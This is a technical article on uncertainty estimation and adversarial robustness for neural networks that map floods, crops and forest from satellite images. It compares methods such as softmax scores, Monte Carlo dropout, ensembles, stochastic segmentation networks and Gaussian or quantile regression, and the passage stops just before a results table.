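# Uncertainty and adversarial robustness in AI models for Earth observation satellite data

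## Satellite images, model outputs and the ways they go wrong

Earth observation means measuring the planet's land, water and air from satellites and aircraft. Governments, relief agencies and scientists use the images to map floods, forests, crops and biomass (the mass of living plant matter), and they increasingly use neural networks to do it. These networks return an answer for any image, including images they should not be used on. Two fields of research address the resulting problems. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off each answer may be, and adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has deliberately altered to produce a wrong answer. Many of the problems in both fields start with the sensor.

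### What the sensors record

Optical sensors passively record sunlight that the ground reflects. The European Sentinel-2 satellites measure 13 wavelength bands, in pixels of 10, 20 or 60 m depending on the band, and cover the globe every five days, according to Google's catalogue page *Sentinel-2*. Vegetation reflects near-infrared light strongly and water reflects almost none, so a few bands are enough to tell them apart on a clear day. But skies are seldom clear during floods. Thick cloud hides the ground, thin cloud and haze mix their own reflected light with the ground's, and cloud shadow darkens land so that it resembles water.

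A hyperspectral sensor splits the same sunlight much more finely, into hundreds of narrow adjoining bands. Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, say these bands make it possible to distinguish materials and even chemical composition. Each narrow band collects little light, so noise makes up a larger part of the reading, and almost none of the ground's signal remains at the wavelengths that water vapour absorbs. Designers compensate in part with larger pixels, about 30 m on several current satellites, but larger pixels more often contain several materials. The sensor records roughly the area-weighted average of those materials' spectra, so a pixel that is half water and half grass may match neither.

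A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses and records the echoes, which works at night and through cloud. Capturing 10 m detail at a wavelength of about 5 cm would require an antenna 4,250 m long, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, so the processing simulates a long antenna by combining echoes from many points along the flight path. Calm water appears black because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, as NASA explains in its advice on reading radar images, while rough ground appears bright because it scatters energy back.

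Flood mapping from radar relies on water looking darker than land, and many of its failures occur where it doesn't. Wind roughens water, which makes it look brighter. Where trees or walls stand in water, the pulse bounces off the water and then off the upright surface, so the flood looks bright. The radar also looks sideways, so steep hills cast radar shadows as dark as water, and the echo from a mountain top can overlap the echo from other ground (layover).

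Speckle appears in radar images even over flat, uniform fields. Each pixel contains many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another, which scatters bright and dark pixels across the image. Travert, Goeury and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of preprocessing, method selection, and hyperparameter tuning*, model the recorded intensity as I = R · S, where R is the true radar reflection and S is a random factor independent of R. Because S multiplies R, the intensity varies more over bright ground than over dark water. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces speckle but also blurs the edges of flooded areas.

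### From sensor to map

Space agencies number the stages of processing satellite data. *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning* (Gou, Salberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which Level 0 is the raw measurement and Level 4 is a finished product for a specific purpose. The levels differ slightly between missions.

A Level-1 Sentinel-2 image of a flooded valley gives reflectance at the top of the atmosphere, which combines light reflected by the ground with the effects of the air. It already contains sensor noise and small position errors. The European Space Agency (ESA) then computes surface reflectance, a step that ESA's *Algorithm overview* splits into scene classification and atmospheric correction. Scene classification sorts the pixels into cloud, cloud shadow, vegetation, soil, water and snow using a series of threshold tests. Each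 test has a level of confidence, and ESA derives a cloud probability from the tests. They can misclassify bright sand and roofs as cloud, and thin cloud as ground.

Atmospheric correction needs an estimate of the haze. The slides *Sentinel-2 Level-2 processing* (2021), on ESA's Sen2Cor software, show a method that estimates haze from dense dark vegetation and uses a fixed visibility when there is too little of it. A valley mostly under brown water may have too little vegetation, so the software would remove a standard amount of haze instead of the actual amount. Corrections for water vapour, slopes and light from neighbouring pixels add further models, which have their own errors.

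The neural network then processes the result as if it were exact. Gou and colleagues list this as one of the obvious limitations of deep learning on satellite data, since the usual methods do not account for uncertainty in the inputs. The network adds its own errors because its training images did not cover such a valley and people had labelled the shoreline incorrectly. Finally, a threshold turns the probabilities into a map, and someone converts the pixel count to hectares.

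Travert and colleagues measured how much the early processing steps matter, using radar images of two floods of the Garonne in France. They combined 26 speckle-filter settings, including no filter, with several mapping methods, from plain brightness thresholds to a convolutional neural network, over a site of 135.82 km². The methods differed by 20 to 30 km² in the area they marked as flooded. On the image of 2 February 2021, changing the window size of one simple filter changed the neural network's flooded area by 38 km², compared with a total flooded area of 83.11 km² in a hydraulic simulation. That change was an extreme case, and the results varied less with other filters. The simulation is not ground truth, but the differences between the maps do not depend on it, and someone who receives only one map cannot see them.

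### What the model outputs

A scene classifier gives one label to a whole image. EuroSAT, a benchmark in Huang and Hu's survey, consists of 27,000 Sentinel-2 images of 64 by 64 pixels in ten land-cover classes. Segmentation labels each pixel, as a flood map requires. Regression predicts a number for each pixel; *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks* (2026) covers building height, tree canopy height and above-ground biomass. An ordinary regression network outputs a single value, such as 23 m, with no estimate of its error. A classifier's output appears to include a measure of uncertainty because its last step is a softmax.

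For each class k the network computes a score z, which can be any number. The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A pixel that scores 2 for water and 0 for land gets a water probability of 0.88. With scores of 4 and 0, the probability is 0.98. The map shows water in both cases, and only the confidence (the probability of the class the model picks) differs. Training widens the gap between scores because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, keeps falling as the correct class's score rises, even for pixels the model already classifies correctly. Confidence on the training images can therefore keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving, and training includes no check that 98% of pixels with a confidence of 0.98 are correct. Agreement between confidence and accuracy is called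 calibration, and researchers measure it on labelled images kept out of training.

Softmax outputs always sum to one, so a model whose only classes are water and land has to divide all the probability for a cloud pixel between them, and it may well give 0.99 to water.

The scores increasingly come from a geospatial foundation model, a large network that its developers pretrain on satellite or aerial images and then adapt to many tasks. Huang and Hu name SkySense, RingMo and Scale-MAE as examples of such models. Pretraining needs few labels or none; in one common scheme, the network learns to fill in masked parts of images. The model's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A user with a few hundred labelled flood images can freeze the encoder, leaving it unchanged, and train only a small output layer, the probe, on the features. This takes little computation and often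 works, but no probe can recover what the encoder has discarded. Training ten probes on one frozen encoder shows how much the probes differ, but it doesn't reveal the encoder errors they share.

### Two kinds of uncertainty at a flood's edge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and a better model would not remove it. For example, a 10 m pixel at the edge of a flood in a radar image can be half water and half wet grass, with its echo multiplied by a random factor due to speckle, and experts may disagree on its label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. For example, a model trained only on images of European farmland has no basis for labelling a pixel in a mangrove swamp, though the right label may be plain to anyone who maps mangroves.

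Gou and colleagues write the two as a sum. For an input x, an output y, and model parameters θ that vary over all the values compatible with the training data,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta])$$

The average variance within the models is the aleatoric part, and the variance between their predictions is the epistemic part. Suppose four separately trained networks each give a probability p of water. If water counts as 1 and land as 0, each network's variance is p(1 − p). If all four give 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is zero. If two give 0.1 and two give 0.9, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. Both cases have a total variance of 0.25 and an average probability of 0.5, so the average probability alone does not distinguish them.

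The arithmetic is exact, but the names of its two parts are open to dispute. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) treats aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the data, independent of any modelling choice. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. The example of the flood's edge supports the review's position. Standing water lies flat, so adding an elevation map to the inputs removes some of the ambiguity. *Overcoming 'Physics Shock' in Earth Observation* (Gebre, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) classes speckle as irreducible noise, but that is true only when working from a single image. Averaging several looks at the same ground suppresses speckle, as NASA notes.

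The processing chain further mixes epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty in the data. When the correction software uses a wrong estimate of haze, the error comes from a model and counts as epistemic. For the flood network that receives the corrected image, the same error is in the data. Gou and colleagues trace this change through the processing levels. They advise estimating the total uncertainty correctly without dwelling on the distinction, since decision-makers need the total most.

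Experiments have not supported the distinction either. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to test twelve methods that produce both estimates. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78, so an image that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the other. Some correlation is genuine, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 0.45 at most. Pairing two unrelated methods, one a specialised detector of unfamiliar inputs, lowered the correlation to 0.15, which looks more promising. None of these experiments used satellite images, but speckle and mixed pixels seem unlikely to make the two uncertainties easier to separate. Gebre and colleagues report that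 an ensemble of flood networks separates sensor noise from unfamiliar terrain. They computed both terms of the sum, but a separate test is needed to show whether each term responds only to its own cause.

### One flood scene in four versions

Suppose a model trained on radar images of European river floods labels 95% of pixels correctly in test images of the same kind. On a clean new image of a valley in the same region, it mistakes a smooth runway for water and misses a flooded orchard. These are ordinary errors. Similar cases appeared in the test images, so such errors are already counted in the 95% figure, and a well-calibrated model would give many of these pixels low confidence.

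The same image might instead arrive with missing lines and heavy receiver noise. This is corruption, which unintentionally degrades the image while the valley itself stays the same. Cloud is the most common corruption in optical images. The 95% no longer holds for a corrupted image, although a person who opened the file would often notice the damage at once.

Distribution shift can be harder to spot, because the image may be flawless. The flood is now in a mangrove delta, where brightness and water are no longer linked as they were on European farmland. Corruption is technically a shift too, since damaged images also differ from the training data, but a separate term is useful because the remedies differ. A cleaner image helps with the missing lines, whereas handling the delta requires labelled images of deltas.

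In the last version, somebody has attacked the image. The changes to the pixel values are too small to notice and stay within a limit called the perturbation budget, but the model now maps the flooded village as dry. Random noise of the same size would probably leave the map much as it was, but the attacker has computed a pattern that exploits this particular model. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The 95% figure can't be relied on here because it describes typical images, and the attacker has searched for an untypical one. The model's confidence may be just as unreliable, since an attacker can aim for a wrong answer with high confidence.

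Relief agencies use flood maps to decide where to send boats, food and money, so mapping a flooded area as dry leaves people waiting for help, and mapping a dry area as flooded sends a crew to the wrong place. In forest monitoring, a missed clearing can keep growing, and a false alarm sends rangers on an unnecessary trip. A biomass model that overestimates by 2% everywhere also overestimates the national total by 2%, no matter how many pixels are included. All of these mistakes do more harm when the model is highly confident, because analysts then have no reason to look at the pixel again or wait for the next satellite pass before acting on the result.

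## Attaching an uncertainty to each class label on a map

A map that shows only the chosen class doesn't show which labels were close calls. A second layer, with an uncertainty score for every pixel, can show an analyst where to check. Methods for computing that layer differ in the kinds of uncertainty they can represent and in how much computation they need. A team does the training runs once, but repeats the forward passes (passes of an image through a network) for every new image.

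### Scores from one network

The softmax already supplies a probability p for each class k, so the cheapest scores take one training run and one forward pass. The maximum probability score is whatever probability remains for the classes the model did not pick:

$$u = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all K classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to log₂K bits, when all classes are equally likely.

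The maximum probability score (one minus the highest class probability) and entropy rank pixels in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a crop model gives one pixel 0.5 for corn and 0.5 for sunflower, and another pixel 0.6 for corn and 0.05 for each of eight other crops. The first pixel is more uncertain by the maximum probability score (0.5 against 0.4), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (2.17 bits against 1). In a well-calibrated model, the maximum probability score equals the chance that the label is wrong, so it is useful for finding errors. Entropy also rises when the model gives many classes a small probability and none a large one, which may be a sign of damaged input.

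Neither score can correct an error in the softmax output, so a cloud pixel given a probability of 0.99 for water has an uncertainty score of only 0.01. According to *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), the entropy of a single forward pass captures aleatoric uncertainty for inputs like those in the training data, and more robust estimates need ensembles or Bayesian methods.

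### Several predictions for the same pixel

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions out of one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each of T passes of the same image gives slightly different probabilities. Their mean is the prediction, and their variance shows how much they differ:

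$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p^{(t)} - \bar p\right)^2$$

Monte Carlo dropout requires one training run and T forward passes. As *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) explains, Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference over the network's parameters, so the variation between passes represents epistemic uncertainty.

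In practice the variance is less clean than that. *Mapping Tomato Cropping Systems in California Using AlphaEarth Geospatial Embeddings* (2026) passed each image tile through its network 100 times and expected high variance near field borders and in mixed pixels, which are ambiguous for any model that works from the same image. Dropout scores also tend to be diffuse. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports that on medical images they mark large regions as somewhat uncertain and do not pinpoint the errors.

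A deep ensemble consists of M networks that differ because each is trained from different random starting values. Each image goes through all M networks and their results are averaged, which requires M training runs and M forward passes per image. The average can be over the probabilities (a mixture) or over the scores that go into the softmax (a product). If two members give water probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4, the mixture gives 0.70 and the product gives 0.89, because a very confident member has more influence on the product.

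Having several predictions makes it possible to split the entropy, much as the variance splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average of each member's entropy. The remainder is the mutual information, I, which measures how much the members disagree.

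If the two members of an ensemble give a pixel flood probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bit, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.53 bit. If both members give a second pixel 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but each member alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. More training data might resolve the uncertainty about the first pixel, but resolving it for the second probably requires a better image.

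Low mutual information shows only that the networks in an ensemble agree. For example, it is 0 when both networks give water a probability of 0.99 on a cloud pixel. Networks that share an architecture, training images and labels can make the same mistakes, and averaging more of them does not reveal these mistakes.

The sub-ensemble is a variant that needs less compute. It trains several output heads on one shared encoder, so each image goes through the encoder once and then through each head. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, built one with ten heads on SAM 2, a large segmentation model pretrained on ordinary photographs and video. Disagreement between the heads does not reveal the encoder's errors, and the same is true of several probes on one frozen encoder.

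### Dirichlet outputs from a single pass

Evidential deep learning tries to separate disagreement from ambiguity with one training run and one forward pass. The last layer drops the softmax and outputs a non-negative number e for each class, which the literature calls evidence. Simple arithmetic then gives the class probabilities and an uncertainty score, the vacuity:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{S}$$

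The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With no evidence for either water or land, both α values are 1, the flood probability is 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. With evidence of 49 for each class, the flood probability is still 0.5 but the vacuity falls to 0.02. In principle, one network can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar pixel from a familiar but ambiguous one.

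Researchers have applied this to satellite images. The smoke classifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery via CBAM-Augmented EfficientNet* (2026) also computes a dissonance score, which rises when the evidence supports competing classes. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026) uses the epistemic score to give rare land classes more weight in training and the aleatoric score to soften the labels of ambiguous images.

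The weakness is that no training label states how much evidence a pixel deserves. The network learns S indirectly, from a loss of the form

$$\sum_k \left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term penalises wrong probabilities. The second shrinks as S grows, so it encourages the network to output more evidence. The KL term pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, with a strength λ that the developer chooses. The developer's choice therefore partly sets the vacuity. In the settings that *probly* (2026) lists for two photograph collections, the final λ is 1.0 for one and 0.01 for the other. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional design choice that comes from the prior and the regulariser.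 A high vacuity over a mangrove swamp may be useful, but it is not a measurement of how little the network has learned about mangroves.

### Errors that come in patches

All of these scores describe one pixel at a time. For example, a radar image may leave it unclear whether a one-hectare orchard of 100 pixels is flooded, so every pixel gets a flood probability of 0.5. If the pixels were independent, almost every random draw would mark 40 to 60 of them as flooded, in a speckled pattern. The real orchard is probably all wet or all dry. Each pixel has the same probability and entropy whether the pixels flood independently or all together, so no per-pixel layer can distinguish the two cases.

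A stochastic segmentation network (SSN) models the link between pixels. Monteiro and colleagues introduced it for medical images in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020). The network outputs a normal distribution over the scores z of all pixels and classes together:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = PP^{T} + D$$

Here μ holds the average scores and Σ describes how they vary together. For an image of 128 by 128 pixels with 18 classes, the full Σ would have about 87 billion entries. In the factorised form, D holds one independent variance per score, and each of the R columns of P describes one pattern in which scores rise and fall together. With R = 10, the network needs only about 3.2 million numbers for P and D.

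A stochastic segmentation network (SSN) needs one training run and one forward pass. Sets of scores are then drawn from the distribution it predicts, and a softmax is applied to each set. This takes little computation because the rest of the network does not run again. Each draw gives a complete alternative map, in which all the pixels of an orchard can change to "flooded" together. The model learns this variation from ambiguity in its training data, so it expresses aleatoric uncertainty. It does not separately measure whether an image is unfamiliar.

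### What the methods cost and deliver on street scenes

Landgraf and colleagues compared several of these methods on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They also tested test-time augmentation, which runs flipped and rescaled copies of an image through an unchanged network and averages the results. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the map and the reference assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them does, and mIoU is the average over classes. They also measured the share of misclassified pixels whose uncertainty was above the median for their image, which would be about half if the uncertainty scores were random.

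| Method | Time per image | mIoU | Wrong pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59 ms | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| Flipped and rescaled copies | 203 ms | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 656 ms | 76.1% | 80.2% |
| Ten heads, shared encoder | 315 ms | 74.4% | 91.7% |
| Evidential output | 73 ms | 70.8% | 51.1% |

The ten heads flagged errors best but lost two points of mIoU, perhaps because each training step updated only one head. They beat the single network at flagging errors by more than 15 points on clear images, but by only about nine in synthetic fog (89.5% against 80.1%) and about two in synthetic rain (83.2% against 80.9%). The evidential scores did no better than chance on clear images, even after Landgraf and colleagues gave the evidence its own head because a single shared head had badly damaged accuracy. They did not test a full deep ensemble.

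Smith and Ferrie (2026) also used driving scenes in *U-SEG*, where they tested 39 ways of generating predictions, including dropout, augmented copies of an image and earlier video frames. A single network was good enough for some tasks. Combining different sources of samples showed the most promise for calibration but otherwise did not beat simpler options. The size of any gain depended heavily on the dataset and the encoder, so these results are weak evidence for how the methods would perform on satellite images.

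### The Google DeepMind comparison on satellite images

In October 2025, Mélanie Rey and four colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, a broad comparison on satellite data. The paper uses two contrasting datasets of Sentinel-2 time series, both with images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 1.28 km on a side. PASTIS has 2,433 series from France, with up to 61 observations over about a year and reliable labels for 18 crop classes. ForTy has about 200,000 samples from around the world. Its labels distinguish natural forest, planted forest and tree crops from other land cover, and come from more than 20 public sources of varying quality.

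Rey and colleagues used UNET3D (purely convolutional), U-TAE (which adds attention over time) and TSViT (a transformer), except on ForTy, where they used only TSViT. They trained each architecture as a single network, as an SSN and as an ensemble of five. They tuned the settings for the single networks and reused them for the SSNs and ensembles, which slightly favours the single networks. The table gives the mIoU on undamaged images, with ensembles that average the scores before the softmax.

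| Architecture and dataset | Single network | SSN | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSViT, PASTIS | 64.77% | 65.35% | 66.23% |
| U-TAE, PASTIS | 62.14% | 62.50% | 62.57% |
| UNET3D, PASTIS | 64.31% | 64.03% | 65.57% |
| TSViT, ForTy | 66.01% | 67.12% | 68.35% |

The ensembles had the highest mIoU in every row, and averaging probabilities instead of scores raised the ForTy figure slightly, to 68.51%. The SSNs beat the single networks except with UNET3D.

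The main test of the uncertainty scores was whether they could identify misclassified pixels. Rey and colleagues flagged every pixel with an uncertainty above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are misclassified, and recall is the share of all misclassified pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold traces a precision-recall curve.

None of the methods did this well. Architecture made the largest difference, with TSViT clearly ahead of the other two whatever the method or score. Within an architecture, single networks, SSNs and ensembles gave nearly the same curves. Maximum probability beat entropy throughout, though only narrowly for TSViT. The scores that need several predictions, which are the variance between ensemble members and the variation in labels across the SSN's sampled maps, did worst. This counts against the usual argument for ensembles, which is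 that disagreement between members justifies the extra training runs.

Precision depends partly on how common errors are, because a random score on a map with 20% wrong pixels already has a precision of 20%. Ensembles probably make fewer errors, so equal curves may slightly understate their performance. The same effect strengthens the result for architecture, because TSViT led even though it had the highest mIoU on PASTIS and so probably the rarest errors. Older work on classifying whole scenes also favoured transformers. Skurikhin, Gopalan and Klein (2023), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Learning Models Applied to Remote Sensing*, compared ten networks on 45 scene types and found the pretrained transformers better calibrated than the convolutional networks.

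Rey and colleagues used the uncertainty to withhold labels from doubtful pixels, then measured the accuracy of the remaining map. Ensembles did best and SSNs came second. The result depends on the accuracy of the labels as well as the quality of the uncertainty scores, and the ensembles started with more accurate labels.

The scores worked much better for whole images. When Rey and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over an image, the average closely tracked the image's mIoU. An analyst could therefore use it to choose which images to inspect first, even if it cannot show which field in the image is wrong.

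In their last experiments, Rey and colleagues added random noise to parts of the test images. On PASTIS, the noise covered whole fields chosen at random, which made up 17.5% of pixels on average. In a second version, used on both datasets, it covered one or two ellipses per image. They set the noise level as a multiple of each band's normal spread and applied the noise to every date in the series.

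At a noise level of 0.25 over fields, the mIoU of the single TSViT fell from 64.8% to 59.8%. Training with the same noise raised it to 64.3%, and raised the SSN's from 59.7% to 65.3%, almost its score on clean images. Training with a different amount of noise than the test images contained was still better than training with none. Ensembles were generally the most accurate under noise, although SSNs sometimes overtook them at high levels. On ForTy, all the models tolerated far more noise, possibly because a model can infer what a damaged patch of a large, uniform forest contains from its surroundings.

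After training with noise, the uncertainty scores could pick out noisy pixels only when the test noise was much stronger than the training noise. A model that has adapted to noise gives noisy pixels about the same uncertainty as clean ones. This is reasonable if it still labels them correctly, but it means the uncertainty layer can no longer be used to find them. Entropy was better than maximum probability at detecting noisy pixels, although maximum probability was better at finding errors. Ensembles performed best on PASTIS and SSNs on ForTy. All the noise was artificial and random, so the results may not apply to cloud or missing lines.

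### When the labels are wrong

Every method so far learns from labels, and labels for satellite images are often poor. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) gives examples from a real flood dataset. One annotator marked some areas of flooded forest as water but not others. Other annotators did not mark water under cloud, although the flood clearly continued there.

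Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, trained networks to estimate this noise. For each class c the network outputs an average score f and a spread σ. The software draws many random scores around f and averages the resulting softmax probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}_c\!\left(\frac{f + \sigma\,\varepsilon_n}{\tau}\right)$$

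The ε values are standard normal random numbers, and τ is a temperature that the developer tunes on validation data. An SSN works in a similar way but also models correlations between pixels. During training, a large σ reduces the penalty for a label that contradicts the prediction, so the network can keep σ large where labels are inconsistent and small where they are consistent. Training takes one run, and prediction takes one forward pass plus sampling in the last layer, which adds little computation. Kondylatos and colleagues used 1,000 draws for this sampling.

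They tested it on four tasks, each with a different source of label noise, and the gains were uneven. For land-cover scenes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.748 to 0.754. For landslides in radar images, where the labels did not line up exactly with the pixels, F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.593, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.660 to 0.640. For volcanic ground deformation, F1 rose from 0.436 to 0.518 with one network and fell from 0.402 to 0.387 with a smaller one. The uncertainty was highest along the edges of landslides, where annotators are most likely to err. In wildfire forecasting, however, the model's uncertainty was low even for its mistakes on the high-danger class.

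A spread σ can capture labelling errors only when they are inconsistent. If every annotator leaves out water under cloud, nothing in the data contradicts the error, and the network will learn it with confidence. Many real labelling errors are consistent in this way.

Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, measured how much patterned errors in training labels reduce map accuracy. They damaged the labels in four ways: shifting them, making them coarser, loosening their outlines and omitting objects. They adjusted the severity so that each damaged set had the same mIoU against the correct labels, then fine-tuned nine encoders in about 10,000 runs over ten datasets. At a label mIoU of 0.70, the maps lost 15.4 points on a burn-scar dataset and 4.7 on a French land-cover dataset. Shifted labels did the least harm on all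 nine datasets where they were tested, although Saif and colleagues had predicted they would do the most.

The effect of real flood labels varied just as widely. Training on flood outlines from the Copernicus emergency service instead of an expert's corrected version lowered the score by 0.8 points. On another dataset, training on labels from an automatic brightness threshold instead of hand-drawn ones lowered it by 10.6 points.

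Two loss functions designed to resist label noise changed the average drop by at most 1.2 points. Correcting labels could help much more. On the burn scar dataset, training on a clean quarter of the images scored 14.4 points higher than training on all of them with heavy coarsening errors. With milder errors, training on all the images was better, and on the French dataset the comparison was inconclusive even with heavy errors.

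### Choosing under a compute budget

If a network can't be retrained, maximum probability is the sensible default for finding doubtful labels. Entropy needs no extra passes through the network and is the better check for noisy input. A team that can run a few passes per image can also run the network on flipped and rescaled copies. Flipping should do less harm to overhead optical images than to street scenes, which have a fixed top and bottom. Flipping a radar image can reverse the side on which shadows fall, so it needs testing first.

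For a team that can do one new training run, an SSN is the option with the best evidence on satellite data. It added only about 1% to TSViT's parameters and improved accuracy with two of the three architectures. It also produces whole alternative maps, which are useful when someone needs the uncertainty of a field or a flooded area. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to a network that already has dropout layers, but in the street-scene test it took eleven times as long as a single network and was only slightly better at flagging errors. An evidential output is nearly as fast as a plain softmax, but its results so far justify it only for a team with the labelled data to check whether its vacuity is informative.

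A deep ensemble of five networks was the most accurate method on clean images in the DeepMind comparison, but it requires five training runs and then five passes for every image. Some of those training runs may be better used to compare architectures. On PASTIS, replacing a single U-TAE with a single TSViT raised mIoU by 2.6 points, while an ensemble of five U-TAEs gained 0.4. Rey and colleagues recommend setting aside labelled images specifically for testing uncertainty, since the ranking of methods changed between tasks and datasets. Where labels are badly wrong, paying annotators to correct a quarter of them may improve the map more than training four extra networks.

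## Attaching an error range to tree height, biomass and other measured quantities

A regression network that predicts a tree height of 23 m doesn't provide even the rough confidence that a classifier gets from its softmax. To get an error range, developers have to change the network's outputs and training loss. The network can predict either a mean and a standard deviation or several percentiles of the possible values. Both methods need only one training run and one forward pass per prediction.

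### A mean and a standard deviation for each pixel

With a Gaussian output, the network gives each pixel a mean μ and a variance σ², and treats the true value as a draw from a normal distribution with those parameters. Statisticians call this heteroscedastic regression, which means that the spread can differ from pixel to pixel. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a true value y is, up to a constant,

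$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

The first term penalises the error, but less so when σ is large. On its own, it could always be reduced by widening the range, so the second term penalises width. For an error of 6 m, the loss is 3.10 with a σ of 3 m, 2.29 with 6 m and 2.61 with 12 m, so the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. The error of a single pixel isn't available in advance, so the network learns the σ that fits the typical error among pixels that look alike. This training needs no uncertainty labels.

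With this loss, a pixel with a σ of 6 m has only a quarter as much influence on the predicted mean during training as a pixel with the same error and a σ of 3 m. The network can therefore learn to report a wide range for difficult forest instead of an accurate height. The normal distribution is also symmetric, so a shrub with a predicted height of 2 m and a σ of 3 m gets a range from −1 to 5 m, which includes impossible negative heights.

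### Percentiles for lopsided errors

Quantile regression assumes no particular distribution. The network outputs, for example, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the possible heights, and trains each with a pinball loss. For a quantile τ and a prediction q,

$$\rho_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 90th percentile, the loss increases by 0.9 for each metre of underprediction and by 0.1 for each metre of overprediction. Raising the predicted value q slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per metre for every label above q and increases it by 0.1 per metre for every label below. The average loss stops falling when nine labels lie below q for each one above, which makes q the 90th percentile. The interval between the predicted 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of the true values. The share it actually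 contains is called its coverage.

### Combining several networks

One network's σ mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble adds the epistemic part. Suppose three members predict heights of 20, 22 and 24 m for a pixel, each with a standard deviation of 3 m. The mean is 22 m. The average variance within the members is 9 m², and the variance between their means is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67 m². The total variance is 11.67 m², so the ensemble's standard deviation is about 3.4 m.

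Disagreement between the ensemble members adds little to the combined standard deviation here because the variances are added, rather than the standard deviations. If the members had predicted 12, 22 and 32 m, the combined standard deviation would be 8.7 m. For quantile networks, averaging the members' 90th percentiles gives an upper limit that does not account for their disagreement, so the members' full distributions have to be pooled before the percentile is taken.

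### Buildings, canopy and biomass from the same network

Ritu Yadav, Andrea Nascetti and Yifang Ban of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared Gaussian and quantile outputs in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*. Each model made predictions at 10 m resolution from a year of monthly Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images. The building height dataset had about 39,000 training and 6,000 test patches from Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The dataset for canopy height and above-ground biomass had 10,227 training and 2,773 test patches of Finnish forest. The reference values came mainly from airborne lidar, which measures height by timing laser pulses.

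The table gives the coverage and the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical error size that weights large errors heavily. Yadav and colleagues state biomass in tonnes per pixel but presumably mean tonnes per hectare, because the values exceed 500 t and a 10 m pixel is a hundredth of a hectare.

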